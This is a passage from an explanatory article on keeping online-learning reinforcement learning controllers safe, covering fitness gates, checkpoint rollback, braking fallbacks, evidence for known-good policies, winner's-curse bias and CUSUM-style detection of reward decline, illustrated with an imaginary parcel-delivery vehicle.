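# Safe fallbacks and checkpoint rollback for controllers that learn online

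## How a controller keeps learning, and three ways to undo a bad change

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as a thermostat or the software that sets a vehicle's speed. Engineers usually fix the controller's rule before the machine goes into service. A controller that learns online keeps adjusting its rule while it works, most often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, scores the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Such a controller can adapt to worn tyres or a heavier load without an engineer's help, but its adjustments can also make it perform worse while the machine is in use. Engineers guard against this with saved copies of earlier rules, tests that an adjustment must pass, and simpler controllers that can take over.

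### The delivery vehicle

The example from here on is an imaginary suitcase-sized vehicle that delivers parcels from a depot along footpaths. Twice a second, its speed controller reads the current speed, the slope, and the distances to the next corner and the nearest obstacle, then picks an acceleration. The rule that maps readings to accelerations is the *policy*. Here it is a neural network, so changing it means changing the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters. After each choice, the software scores that half-second with a number called the *reward*, which adds points for ground covered and subtracts points for braking hard enough to throw the parcels about. One trip of about five minutes, or 600 decisions, is an *episode*, and its total reward is its *return*.

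When the vehicle is working properly, its return has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Weather and pedestrians account for the spread. If the returns are normally distributed, about one trip in 160 will return less than 75 without any fault.

Rewards often arrive well after the action that earned them, so many learners also train a second network, called a *value function* or *critic*, to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given situation. They also keep a *replay buffer* of past experience to learn from. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the buffer can hold experience from earlier versions of the policy, in which case learning from it is *off-policy*. The delivery vehicle's buffer holds the last 60,000 decisions, or 100 trips.

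### One turn of the loop

For example, at the start of one half-second step, the vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second, 8 metres short of a corner. The policy picks gentle braking, with a little random variation, because a controller that never varies its actions gathers no evidence about the alternatives. The vehicle slows, and the reward is 0.2. The software stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in the replay buffer.

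Then comes the update. Suppose the critic's estimate was 15 for the first situation and is 16 for the next one. Future rewards count for slightly less than present ones, by a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, so the critic now has a second estimate for the first situation: 0.2 + 0.99 × 16 = 16.04. This one deserves more weight than the old 15, since it contains one real reward. The critic moves part of the way towards it:

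v(s) ← v(s) + α [ r + γ v(s′) − v(s) ]

With a step size α of 0.1, the estimate goes from 15 to 15.104. The term in brackets, here +1.04, is also used to update the policy. Gentle braking turned out better than the critic estimated, so the update makes it more likely in similar situations. Because a neural network has no separate entry for each situation, the same update also changes values and actions for situations the vehicle was not in. The vehicle takes the next corner with the new policy, and the loop repeats.

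Real systems update at different rates. The driving policy in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) updated its parameters after every step. Its designers first trained it to imitate human control inputs from camera images. It then kept learning and improved substantially in a simulated racing game and on a real line-following task. Other methods collect whole episodes and update in batches. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) give the general procedure as an algorithm that interacts for some number of steps, adds the result to the data, updates the policy, and repeats. Learning continues from the updated policy whether or not it is better than the old one.

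### Why performance does not rise steadily

A controller updates on limited evidence, so an update can make it worse. Suppose slightly bolder cornering lowers the vehicle's average return by 2 points, and someone compares ten bold trips with ten ordinary ones. If each trip's return has a variance of 100, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(100/10 + 100/10), about 4.5, so the bolder style will look better roughly one time in three. A gradient, the direction in which an update moves the weights, can be wrong for the same reason when the learner estimates it from few samples. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) mapped how reward changed with the weights of a simulated humanoid's policy. The map was very noisy when made from few samples, but using many samples revealed a smooth slope.

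Small changes to the weights can also change behaviour a lot. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN, a learning algorithm for Atari video games, a single gradient update altered the preferred action in about 10% of all states. Much of that change may be harmless. Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023) measured the harmful part in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They applied 1,000 different single updates to each of 600 policies that three popular algorithms had produced for simulated robots, and ran every result. For many policies, some updates cut the return to less than half its usual level, and for the most fragile policies roughly one update in ten did so. Failing runs earned reward at almost the same rate as successful ones until the robot made a sudden misstep. These robots are mostly legged machines that can fall over, and a wheeled vehicle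 at walking pace probably has fewer ways to fail so abruptly. Still, the drops occurred with the simulator's randomness switched off, so random events in the simulation cannot explain them.

The critic adds errors of its own. In the example, its new estimate relied on another estimate, the 16, which is called *bootstrapping*. Any error in the 16 passes back to the 15, and then to the estimates for situations that lead there. Bootstrapping becomes dangerous when combined with off-policy data and function approximation, the use of a network that generalises across situations. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents it as the main account of why value learning diverges, though it notes an example of divergence without off-policy data. The critic's estimates are also an unreliable guide to how unstable the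 policy has become. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) compared the spread of returns after single updates with the spread of the critic's estimates and found a correlation of 0.74 for one simulated robot but only 0.20 for another.

In ordinary machine learning the training data are fixed, but here the policy produces them. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) explains that a changed policy visits different states and earns different returns, so both the critic's inputs and its targets shift. This helps the learner while the policy is improving, but once performance falls, the data may be too poor for the learner to recover quickly, as Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues describe in *Ctrl-Z* (2019). If an update leaves the delivery vehicle driving at a fraction of its normal speed, every trip adds more slow driving to the buffer. After 100 such trips the last record of normal driving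 has gone, and the learner has only its random variations to show it that faster was better.

Designers can limit how much each update changes the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, discourages any update that moves the policy far from the one that collected the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that sampled trips are "local evidence" about the old policy, and a very different new policy may favour actions that looked good through luck. Limiting updates reduces the problem without removing it, since PPO was one of the three algorithms in the experiment by Rahn and colleagues. Dasagi and colleagues object that a limit on large harmful changes also limits large improvements, so they argue for letting the learner move freely and repairing the damage afterwards.

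### One faulty update, handled three ways

Suppose the vehicle has spent a dry week on a route with wide corners. The next update raises its cornering speed everywhere. On its normal routes the expected return drops from 100 to 70, because the vehicle now arrives at tight corners too fast and brakes hard. The policy in use before the update is the *incumbent*, and the updated one is the *candidate*.

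A *fitness gate* tests a candidate policy before the vehicle adopts it. The vehicle drives 20 test trips with the current policy and 20 with the candidate, in a simulator or on a closed course that resembles the normal routes. If the spread of returns stays at 10, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3.2, so a gap of 30 points is easy to detect. The gate rejects the candidate before it is used to deliver any parcels. Each update requires 40 test trips, and even then a drop of 3 points would fall within the noise. The test conditions also matter, since a gate that tested only on wide, dry corners would have accepted this candidate.

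A *rollback* undoes an update after performance declines. Without a gate, the vehicle adopts the candidate and its next five trips return about 70 each. This sets off a *trigger*, a measured condition that the operator chose in advance, which here is an average return below 85 over five trips. The software then replaces the current weights with those of a *checkpoint*, a copy saved before the update. The vehicle has still lost about 150 points of return over the five bad trips, and the rollback cannot recover them. As Luo and colleagues point out, a rollback restores only computational state, so it cannot repair a crushed parcel. They add that an old policy may no longer fit the rest of an updated system, so they recommend restoring a compatible set of components together.

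Restoring the weights also does not explain why the learner went wrong, and with the same data and settings, the learner may well repeat the mistake. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents rather than vehicles, deals with this by resuming training after each rollback with a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive to keep the agent's behaviour varied.

A *fallback* acts within seconds, during the trip. The vehicle comes out of a corner at 3 metres per second, and there is a pushchair on the path. Its brakes can slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 3²/(2 × 1.5) = 3 metres to stop. A monitor compares the gap with this stopping distance and hands control to a fixed braking routine shortly before the gap shrinks to 3 metres. At 4 metres the vehicle is still in a *recoverable state*, one from which the fallback controller can keep it safe, but at 2 metres no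 controller can prevent contact.

The braking routine leaves the network's faulty weights in place, so the vehicle will come out of the next corner just as fast and the monitor will have to step in again. Researchers who train small cars on real tracks accept these repeated interventions because a controller makes many mistakes while it learns, and those mistakes must not wreck the car. *ReBound* (2026) describes two such projects. In one, a model-based supervisor guarded the car while it learned. In the other, a baseline controller drove the car back to a reference path whenever it left the track.

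An operator can benefit from using all three at once. The braking routine protects the vehicle on the first bad trip, which a rollback cannot do. The rollback removes a fault that would otherwise trigger the braking routine at every corner, and the gate stops many such faults from reaching the road.

### What "divergence" can mean

Saying that a learning controller has diverged can mean that its rewards have fallen and stayed down, that the numbers inside it are growing without bound, or that it is breaking a safety limit. Each can happen without the other two, so a trigger built for one can miss the others.

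Reward can collapse even when a controller breaks no safety limit and its weights stay moderate. The delivery vehicle, for example, could learn to stay parked. *Zero Collapse* (2026) trained a policy and critic together to bid in a simulated auction, which has no safety limit to break. At one learning rate, all three runs improved, then dropped to nearly zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. At a tenth of that rate, no run collapsed within the experiment's 500 rounds, but those runs learned so slowly that this proves little.

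Researchers must choose how long a drop in performance has to last before it counts as collapse. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), which used a simulated four-legged robot, required a drop of at least 8,000 points from an earlier peak that lasted 4 million steps, in order to exclude brief dips after single updates. Unlike an experimenter, an operator with a vehicle on the street cannot wait that long.

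Numbers can run away without any loss of reward. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain a classic example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. There are two states, every reward is zero, and the critic has a single weight w. It values the first state at w and the second at 2w, so the correct answer is w = 0. Now let the learner update only the first state, which leads to the second. The update rule given earlier becomes

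w ← w + α (2γ − 1) w

For any γ above one half, each update pushes w further from zero. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and is about 11,500 times its starting size after 100 updates. The return is zero throughout, as before.

Larger systems show a milder form of this problem. The same team ran many variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with rewards scaled so that no true value could exceed 100. In 61% of the runs with the simplest learning rule, the estimates passed that bound. Estimates often rose above a million but typically came back down, and none overflowed. Runs with unrealistic values generally played worse, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the critic still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. An unrealistic value estimate is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak grounds for a rollback by itself.

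A controller can break a safety limit while its return is high. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for research on safe learning, scores reward for the task and cost for unsafe behaviour separately. In its velocity tasks, a robot gets more reward for moving faster but must respect a speed limit. *UNIQ* (2024) reports results for trained policies on such a task, with a simulated running robot and a cost limit of 25. A policy trained to respect the limit had a return of about 2,751 and a cost of 14. One trained without it had a return of 3,027, which is 10% higher, and a cost of 627, which is 25 times the limit. The delivery vehicle could fail in the same way, because its reward depends on distance covered and has no term for the local speed limit. If it learned to speed on straight, empty paths, its return might rise from 100 to 110, and a trigger that checked only for falling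 return would not fire.

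## What makes a policy known-good

A rollback or fallback helps only if the policy it switches to performs acceptably. Calling that policy *known-good* means there is evidence that it performs acceptably under stated conditions. The evidence may be a proof about a model, a statistical test, or just the best score so far, and these justify very different amounts of trust.

### Three grades of evidence

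The vehicle's braking routine can be a *verified controller*. An engineer models the brakes as slowing the vehicle by 1.5 metres per second every second, then proves that the routine stops it within the calculated stopping distance from any speed, including speeds at which nobody has tested it. The proof holds only where the model is accurate. It also doesn't establish that the routine earns a good return, since a vehicle that brakes all day is safe but delivers nothing.

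A *statistical test* supports a claim about average performance. Suppose the operator freezes a checkpoint, decides in advance to drive 20 new trips, and gets an average return of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√20, about 2.2, so the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the true mean is at least 100 − 1.645 × 2.2, or about 96. This claim covers only the average over trips with the same mix of routes and weather, and a single trip may still return 80.

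Showing that a new policy is not much worse than a stored one can take many trials. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, calculate how many are needed for robot tasks that end in success or failure. They require that the new policy be no more than 5 percentage points worse than the stored one on old tasks, and they allow a 5% chance of ever accepting a violation. In the easiest case, the two policies succeed and fail on exactly the same trials. With three comparisons to make, a test that uses only the range of possible outcomes then needs 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison, while one that counts how often the policies disagree needs 117. A pass does not cover later changes in the tasks, tasks outside the test, or physical hazards.

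The weakest evidence is the *best score so far*. It takes little extra work to collect, because learners usually produce scores anyway. A checkpoint that beat the others on the trips that happened to count is worth testing next, but there is little reason to expect it to get the same score again.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the learner saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true mean return of 100, and the operator scores each on 20 trips. Each average has a standard error of 2.24. The largest of 20 independent normal draws lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about

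100 + 1.87 × 2.24 = 104.2

The winning checkpoint's score overstates its true performance by about 4 points, or 0.42 standard deviations of a single trip's score, even though all the checkpoints are equally good.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper limit on this bias of √((M − 1)/M × S) for M unbiased estimates, where S is the sum of their variances. For the vehicle, the limit is √(0.95 × 20 × 5), or 9.7 points. The bias is particularly large when the true means are nearly equal, as they may well be late in training. If one checkpoint were 15 points better than the rest, it would be selected almost every time and its score would have little bias.

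If the recorded score is inflated, later policies seem to have declined even when they haven't. Suppose a trigger fires when the average of 20 trips falls more than 5 points below the reference. A healthy policy with a true mean of 100 sets off the trigger in about one check in 80 if the reference is also 100, but in more than one in three if the reference is 104.2.

Scoring every checkpoint on more trips would reduce the bias, but getting it below 1 point would take about 350 trips per checkpoint, or 7,000 in all. The operator can instead drive the winner on 20 fresh trips and record that average, because those trips played no part in choosing it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that this bias, known as the winner's curse, arises when someone chooses a policy and evaluates it on the same data. It adds that existing corrections work well for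 a finite set of candidates, and a folder of checkpoints is such a set.

In practice, selection bias and real decline often occur together. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, scored about 20 checkpoints per training run on 100 episodes each. Depending on the learning method, the best checkpoint's success rate exceeded the average of the last five by 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points. Luck could explain much of a gap that size. If 20 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50%, the best one would score about 9 points too high. But luck cannot explain one method's results at closing a dishwasher, where the runs peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%. The benchmark reports the average of the last five checkpoints because that choice is fixed in advance, which makes the comparison between methods fair but doesn't identify a policy for an operator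 to restore.

Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) ran into both problems on real hardware in *NFQ2.0*. Their controller learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it, and they scored it on a single test episode after every training episode. In one run, the policy from episode 74 had the best score. They then tested it and four later policies in five longer trials each, from random starting positions. Policy 74 had needed 59 steps to bring the pole upright in its single test, but it averaged 70 in the new trials. Policy 134 held the pole closer to vertical, 1.24 degrees off on average compared with 1.68 for policy 74, and the researchers judged it the best. Policy 105 had looked fine in its single test but dropped the pole in several of the new trials.

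The scores in all five of their runs also worsened slightly between about 120 and 200 episodes because of how the policies were tested. Each test started from wherever training had left the cart. As data accumulated, the updates took longer and the pole lost more of its leftover swing before the test began, so later policies had a harder start. After about 200 episodes the policies themselves got worse, and most dropped the pole, let it stray or let the cart drift off centre. Separating worse policies from harder starts would require trials from comparable starting positions.

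### Choosing among the policies a learner has visited

Many software libraries simply return the last policy when training ends. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured what this costs. They ran PPO on seven simulated control tasks, 30 times each, and drove every policy it visited from the same 500 starting states to get a close estimate of its true return. They then compared three ways to choose a policy:

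- *last* keeps the newest one.
- *train* keeps the one with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes.
- *validation* runs separate test episodes and keeps the one that scores best.

To illustrate their three measures, suppose that after 200 updates the vehicle's best policy so far has a true return of 100, the current one 85 and the worst 20, with a mean of 70 across all the policies.

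- *Degradation* is how far the current policy has fallen from the best, as a share of the distance from the best to the mean (or to the current policy, if that is lower). Here it is (100 − 85)/(100 − 70) = 0.5.
- *Accuracy* is how much of the range from worst to best the chosen policy recovers. For *last*, it is (85 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.81.
- *Efficiency* is how early the learner first reached the chosen policy's return, as a share of the updates so far. If it first reached 85 at update 60, efficiency is 60/200 = 0.3, and the other 140 updates bought nothing that *last* could deliver.

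*Validation* is judged against the best policy that the learner could have reached by spending the testing time on more learning, so that time counts against the method.

Median degradation ranged from 0.02 in a lunar-landing game to 0.44 for a two-legged walker. Each method usually returned a policy not far from the best. The researchers divided every run into an early, a middle and a late phase, which gave 21 combinations of task and phase. Median accuracy was at least 0.75 in 20 of them for *last* and *train*, and in all 21 for *validation*. However, high accuracy is easy to reach because the worst policy in a run is often a barely trained one that acts almost at random. In the example above, an accuracy of 0.81 corresponds to a loss of 15 points per trip. Efficiency differed more clearly between the methods, with a median of at least 0.75 in 6 combinations for *last*, 12 for *train* and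 19 for *validation*.

Validation helped most when training had gone badly. Excluding ties, it chose a better policy than *last* in 66% of comparisons where degradation was below 0.25, 95% where it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and all where it was above 0.75. Training scores were a weak substitute for validation. The 50 episodes came from several successive policies and included random exploratory actions, and the learner had used the same data for its updates. Their average tended to rise smoothly and to show drops late, if at all. A running average over the vehicle's delivery trips would have some of the same faults.

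Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend drawing five starting states once and keeping them for the whole run. After each round of learning, the system checks whether another test would keep the total resources used for testing to no more than 20% of those used for learning. If so, it runs the current policy from the five starting states without exploration. If the policy's average beats the record, the system saves the policy and the new record.

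Five episodes can be enough to compare policies because every policy faces the same five starts, which removes much of the noise. Rankings from five starts had an average correlation of between 0.84 and 0.98 with rankings from 500, depending on the task. Using more starts per test meant fewer tests fit within the budget, so good policies that appeared between tests were missed.

The evidence comes from one learning algorithm in simulation, and the researchers picked the five starts and the 20% limit because they worked best on these same seven tasks. For the vehicle, a 20% limit would allow about four tests of five trips for every 100 deliveries. Street trips are also less repeatable than simulated ones because pedestrians and weather vary, so an average of five trips could have a standard error of up to 4.5 points. The saved record would still be biased upwards, so the operator should test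 the chosen checkpoint again on new trips before using its score as a reference.

### TD7: checkpoints from training episodes

An older method avoids separate test episodes. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) added checkpoints and several other changes to an existing algorithm, TD3, and named the result TD7. Checkpoints were useful because TD3's performance could drop sharply. Late in a long training run, about 30% of evaluations were followed, within the next ten, by one that was at least 50% worse.

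These learners normally update after every step, so the policy changes during an episode and the return doesn't measure any single policy. TD7 keeps the policy fixed for up to 20 episodes, stores the experience as usual, and then makes all the postponed updates at once. It uses the same episodes for training and evaluation.

If the policy's return in any of these episodes falls below the checkpoint's worst return, TD7 ends the assessment and resumes training. Suppose the vehicle checkpoint's lowest return on any trip was 81. A policy with a mean of 70 would fall below 81 on about 86% of its trips, so TD7 would usually reject it after one or two. A policy that stays above 81 for all 20 trips becomes the new checkpoint. Using the minimum also penalises erratic policies, which a mean over a few trips can miss.

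During the first 750,000 steps, TD7 assesses each policy on one episode, because holding a poor policy fixed for longer slows learning. When it switches to 20 episodes, it multiplies the checkpoint's recorded score by 0.9 once, in case that score came from a lucky episode.

When a policy fails its assessment, the learner keeps training from it instead of rolling back, and the checkpoint takes over only when someone wants to use the result. This suits a simulator, where a bad training trip does little harm. But the delivery vehicle learns from its real deliveries, so its operator would have to reserve some trips for the checkpoint, perhaps those with fragile parcels, and accept the learner's current policy on the others.

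The table gives average returns after 5 million steps, over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Simulated robot | Checkpoint chosen by minimum | Checkpoint chosen by mean of 20 | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18,165 ± 255 | 18,137 ± 417 | 18,328 ± 331 |
| Hopper | 4,075 ± 225 | 4,061 ± 160 | 3,851 ± 372 |
| Walker2d | 7,397 ± 454 | 7,347 ± 459 | 6,519 ± 209 |
| Ant | 10,133 ± 966 | 9,866 ± 804 | 10,388 ± 1,024 |
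| Humanoid | 10,281 ± 588 | 9,850 ± 497 | 9,521 ± 820 |

Checkpoints clearly helped only Walker2d, by 13%. The intervals do not confirm that the minimum did better than the mean, so the main reason to use the minimum is that it saves episodes. In another comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues trained TD7 as usual for a million steps but then used the current policy in place of the checkpoint. This lowered Hopper's return from 3,512 to 2,940 and changed the other four robots' returns by less than 6%. Adding checkpoints to plain TD3 gave mixed results, including a 17% lower return on Walker2d. Long assessments from the start did the most harm. With up to 50 episodes per assessment, Humanoid's return after 300,000 steps was 2,060, compared with 5,332 for standard TD7.

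Echevarrieta and colleagues have since suggested using early stopping like TD7's to reduce the resources their validation tests need. They would need to avoid a weakness of TD7, which never runs the checkpoint again after saving it. A checkpoint whose minimum score was high by luck can therefore remain the saved one for a long time, and its recorded minimum stays the same even if the environment changes.

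### Ranking checkpoints without driving them

Sometimes even five test trips per checkpoint are too many. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, rank checkpoints from recordings of successful runs that the learner did not train on. At each recorded moment, their method asks what the checkpoint would do and compares the answer with the recorded action. It also looks up similar moments in the recordings to see how much successful actions varied there. A deviation δ within that normal variation η scores 1. A larger one scores

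w = exp(−(δ/η − 1))

The method multiplies these scores as the recording goes on and averages the running product. This makes early mistakes count for more, since a robot that goes wrong early would never have reached the later moments. Suppose the vehicle's checkpoint deviates once in a trip of 600 decisions, by twice the normal variation. That moment scores 0.37. The trip scores 0.47 if the deviation comes after 100 decisions and 0.89 if it comes after 500.

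On eight simulated two-armed tasks, with 12 checkpoints per run, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.83 with the checkpoints' real success rates, compared with 0.52 for ordinary validation loss. It placed the best checkpoint first in 44% of runs and in the top five in 95%. Kim and colleagues also ran 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, where the rankings again agreed with success rates. They then disturbed one policy in two ways, either slightly everywhere or more strongly at a few critical moments. Average prediction error rose by about 2.5% both times, but success fell by 4 percentage points with the slight disturbance and by 40 with the stronger one. RACE's score fell by 1% and 53%, respectively.

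RACE ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, so Kim and colleagues say that the selected checkpoints still need trials in deployment. Recordings also can't show how a policy would behave in situations that only its own mistakes lead to. The policies in the study learned by imitation, so closeness to a good recording was a natural standard. A reinforcement learner that had found a better way to take corners might score badly because its driving would differ from the recording. For the vehicle, RACE could cut 12 checkpoints to five, which the operator would then test on the road.

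### When to replace the reference

If the first known-good policy remains the permanent reference, it becomes too low a standard as the learner improves. Ma and Wu illustrate this with a made-up sequence of success rates on one task: 0.30, then 0.90, then 0.26. If the rule allows a drop of 0.05 from the initial policy, the limit is 0.25, so the last policy passes even though the learner has lost all of its improvement and does slightly worse than it did at the start.

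Replacing the reference after every accepted update can let a series of small permitted losses add up to a large one. Replacing it whenever a policy gets a higher score brings back the selection bias. Ma and Wu propose promoting an accepted policy to reference only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement over the old reference is at least zero. In their example, once the policy at 0.90 has passed this check, the limit rises to 0.85 and the policy at 0.26 fails. As long as the confidence intervals hold, the reference never gets worse on a fixed set of conditions. The check needs no extra trials because it uses the interval from the test that admitted the policy.

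Policies that are only slightly better may never be promoted. With 20 trips per policy, a single test at 95% confidence requires an observed gain of at least 1.645 standard errors, or 5.2 points. A policy that is truly 3 points better would pass about one time in four. The rule therefore protects demonstrated improvements, and the policy it protects may be worse than the best one the learner ever had. Ma and Wu did not measure how much promotion helps in practice, because the policies in their simulation were often near-perfect when they were admitted.

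### When conditions change

This evidence applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. Suppose frost arrives. The vehicle's checkpoint averaged 100 on dry paths, but on ice it takes corners too fast and averages 60. The current policy has learned to brake a little earlier, but its average has dropped from 100 to 75. That is below 85, so the trigger from the first section fires. The rollback lowers the score by another 15 points per trip and discards what the current policy had learned about ice. The average is still below 85, so the trigger fires again.

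Ma and Wu hold that a claim that a policy is known-good expires when the distribution of tasks changes, and that someone must then make a new one. They describe restoring a checkpoint as a recovery action, which doesn't guarantee that either the restored policy or the one it replaces still suits the environment. The operator can test both by alternating them under present conditions. Ten trips with each are enough to detect a gap of 15 points of return per trip. With a gap of that size, the test loses about 150 points, because ten of the trips use the worse policy.

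A proof can also stop applying when conditions change. If ice reduces the vehicle's braking from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 9 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. A monitor that still uses the old figure would start the verified braking routine 6 metres too late.

It therefore makes sense to save the test conditions with each checkpoint: the routes, the weather, the load, the state of the tyres and brakes, the reward formula, and the number of fresh trips used to calculate the score. When one of these changes, the operator can mark the checkpoint as untested but keep it, because the dry-path policy may be the best one available again when the ice melts.

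## Detecting that reward has fallen

A delivery vehicle that is working normally earns less than 85 points of reward on about one trip in 15. If the operator restored a checkpoint after every such trip, the vehicle would keep losing good updates. If the operator waited for 100 poor trips, the evidence would be strong, but a policy earning 10 points less per trip would already have lost 1,000 points. Every trigger trades off *false alarms*, when it fires although nothing is wrong, against *detection delay*, the number of trips between the fall and the alarm.

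*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, measures false alarms by the average number of observations before one occurs. A stricter threshold lengthens that interval but also delays the detection of real changes. For any one test, the operator can only choose how to balance the two, but some tests detect changes faster than others at the same false alarm rate.

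### From a moving average to CUSUM

The trigger in the first section fires when the average reward over five trips falls below 85. Its false alarms are several thousand trips apart, but it is slow to detect moderate declines. If the policy's mean reward drops to 90, each check has only a 13% chance of catching the decline, and the trigger takes roughly 20 trips to fire.

A longer window makes small falls easier to detect but slows the response to large ones. A five-trip average has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a fall from 100 to 95 is hard to detect. A 20-trip average is precise enough to show that fall, but after a collapse to 70 it drops by only 1.5 points per trip, because the first bad trip is averaged with 19 normal ones. The operator would have to know the size of the fall in advance to choose the right window.

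The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, has no fixed window. It keeps one number, S, which starts at zero. After each trip with return R, the software computes

S ← max(0, S + (100 − R) − 5)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 50. The 5 is the *allowance*, usually half the size of the fall that the operator wants to catch. While the vehicle is healthy, 100 − R averages zero, so the allowance pulls S down by 5 points per trip. The floor at zero stops a run of good trips from building up credit that could hide a later decline. If the mean return drops to 90, S rises by an average of 5 points per trip and reaches 50 after about ten.

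Suppose nine trips return 92, 85, 97, 78, 94, 83, 96, 88 and 84. S takes the values 3, 13, 11, 28, 29, 41, 40, 47 and 58, and the alarm sounds on the ninth trip, even though no single return was remarkable. We can also use S to estimate the new mean as 100 − 5 − 58/9, or about 88.6, where 9 is the number of trips since S was last zero.

A table of average run lengths from SAS, a statistical software company, confirms the delay. With these settings, a healthy process goes 931 observations between false alarms on average, and a fall of one standard deviation takes 10.4 observations to detect. A 5-point fall in the vehicle's return would take 38 trips to detect, and a 20-point fall would take 4. Lowering the alarm level to 40 would cut the delay for a 10-point fall to 8.4 trips, but false alarms would come every 335 trips. Raising it to 60 would lengthen the delay to 12.4 trips, with false alarms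 every 2,553 trips. Accepting two extra trips of delay therefore makes false alarms almost three times rarer, which is usually worthwhile.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that, as false alarms become very rare, no procedure with the same false-alarm interval has a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Later work made the result exact. The result assumes that the observations are independent and that the operator knows their distribution before and after the change. The review also calls the worst-case delay pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful possible data before the change.

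CUSUM has only a limited advantage over averages. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares it with a limit on single observations and with an *exponentially weighted* average, which gradually gives old observations less weight. After each trip, that average becomes 0.2 times the new return plus 0.8 times the old average. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, with shifts converted to the vehicle's points. These tests check for rises as well as falls, so they give false alarms about twice as often as the one-sided version.

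| Shift in mean | Single observation, limit of 3 standard deviations | Exponentially weighted average | CUSUM | CUSUM starting halfway to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 | 430 |
| 5 points | 155 | 40.4 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| 10 points | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 20 points | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 points | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

A well-tuned exponential average performs about as well as CUSUM. The single-observation limit detects a collapse slightly faster but is very slow to detect anything smaller, so engineers often run it alongside CUSUM. The last column is useful after a rollback. If the restored policy is also faulty, starting S at 25 instead of zero reveals the fault sooner but causes slightly more false alarms.

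All these figures depend on the reference of 100. If selection bias has inflated the reference by 5 points, the one-sided CUSUM gives a false alarm every 38 trips instead of every 931. If the operator leaves the reference at 100 after the policy has improved to 110, S stays near zero even when the policy falls back to 100.

### Rewards that depend on one another

CUSUM on whole trips can be updated only when a trip ends. Testing the rewards within a trip could detect a drop sooner, but those rewards are correlated, and some are noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured both effects in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Rewards were correlated over hundreds of time steps, and both the strength of the correlations and the size of the noise depended on how far into the episode the robot was.

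Their method treats an episode as a list of rewards X with a known covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each reward varies and how strongly each pair moves together. If every reward falls by the same amount and the rewards are normally distributed, the most powerful test uses the score

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a column of ones. The test declares a decline when s is too low. If the rewards are independent, the formula simply divides each one by its variance before adding them up, so quiet parts of the episode count for more.

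Suppose half of each trip runs along an empty lane, where the total reward has a variance of 10, and the other half runs through a busy square, where it has a variance of 90. The return for the whole trip then has the usual standard deviation of 10. If a fault lowers the reward by 5 points in each half, the plain return falls by 1 standard deviation. The weighted score falls by 1.67 of its own standard deviations, which makes the fault easier to detect.

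But the weighting assumes that the loss is evenly spread. If the vehicle loses all 10 points in the busy square, the weighted score falls by only 0.33 standard deviations. If bolder driving gains 2 points in the lane and loses 12 in the square, the score rises. Greenberg and Mannor had this problem when they lengthened the pole in a simulated pendulum task, where the noise variance at different steps differed by up to five orders of magnitude. Their second test looks for a decline in only part of the episode by adding up the lowest entries of Σ⁻¹(X − μ), where μ is the normal reward at each step. It worked for stronger gravity on HalfCheetah but not for the longer pole. Running it in parallel with two standard tests, a test on the plain mean and Hotelling's test, gave reasonable results in every case they tried.

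Repeated testing also requires a stricter threshold. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, applied to 30 independent batches, has a 79% chance of at least one. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which is too strict when the tests reuse much of the same data. Greenberg and Mannor instead find the threshold by simulation. For the vehicle, the steps would be as follows:

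1. Record a few hundred trips by a healthy, fixed policy.
2. Draw 60 of these trips at random, allowing repeats, and string them together. The first 30 provide history, and the other 30 are the period under test.
3. Run every planned test at every planned moment in that period, and keep the smallest p-value. (A p-value is the chance that a healthy policy would give a result at least this low.)
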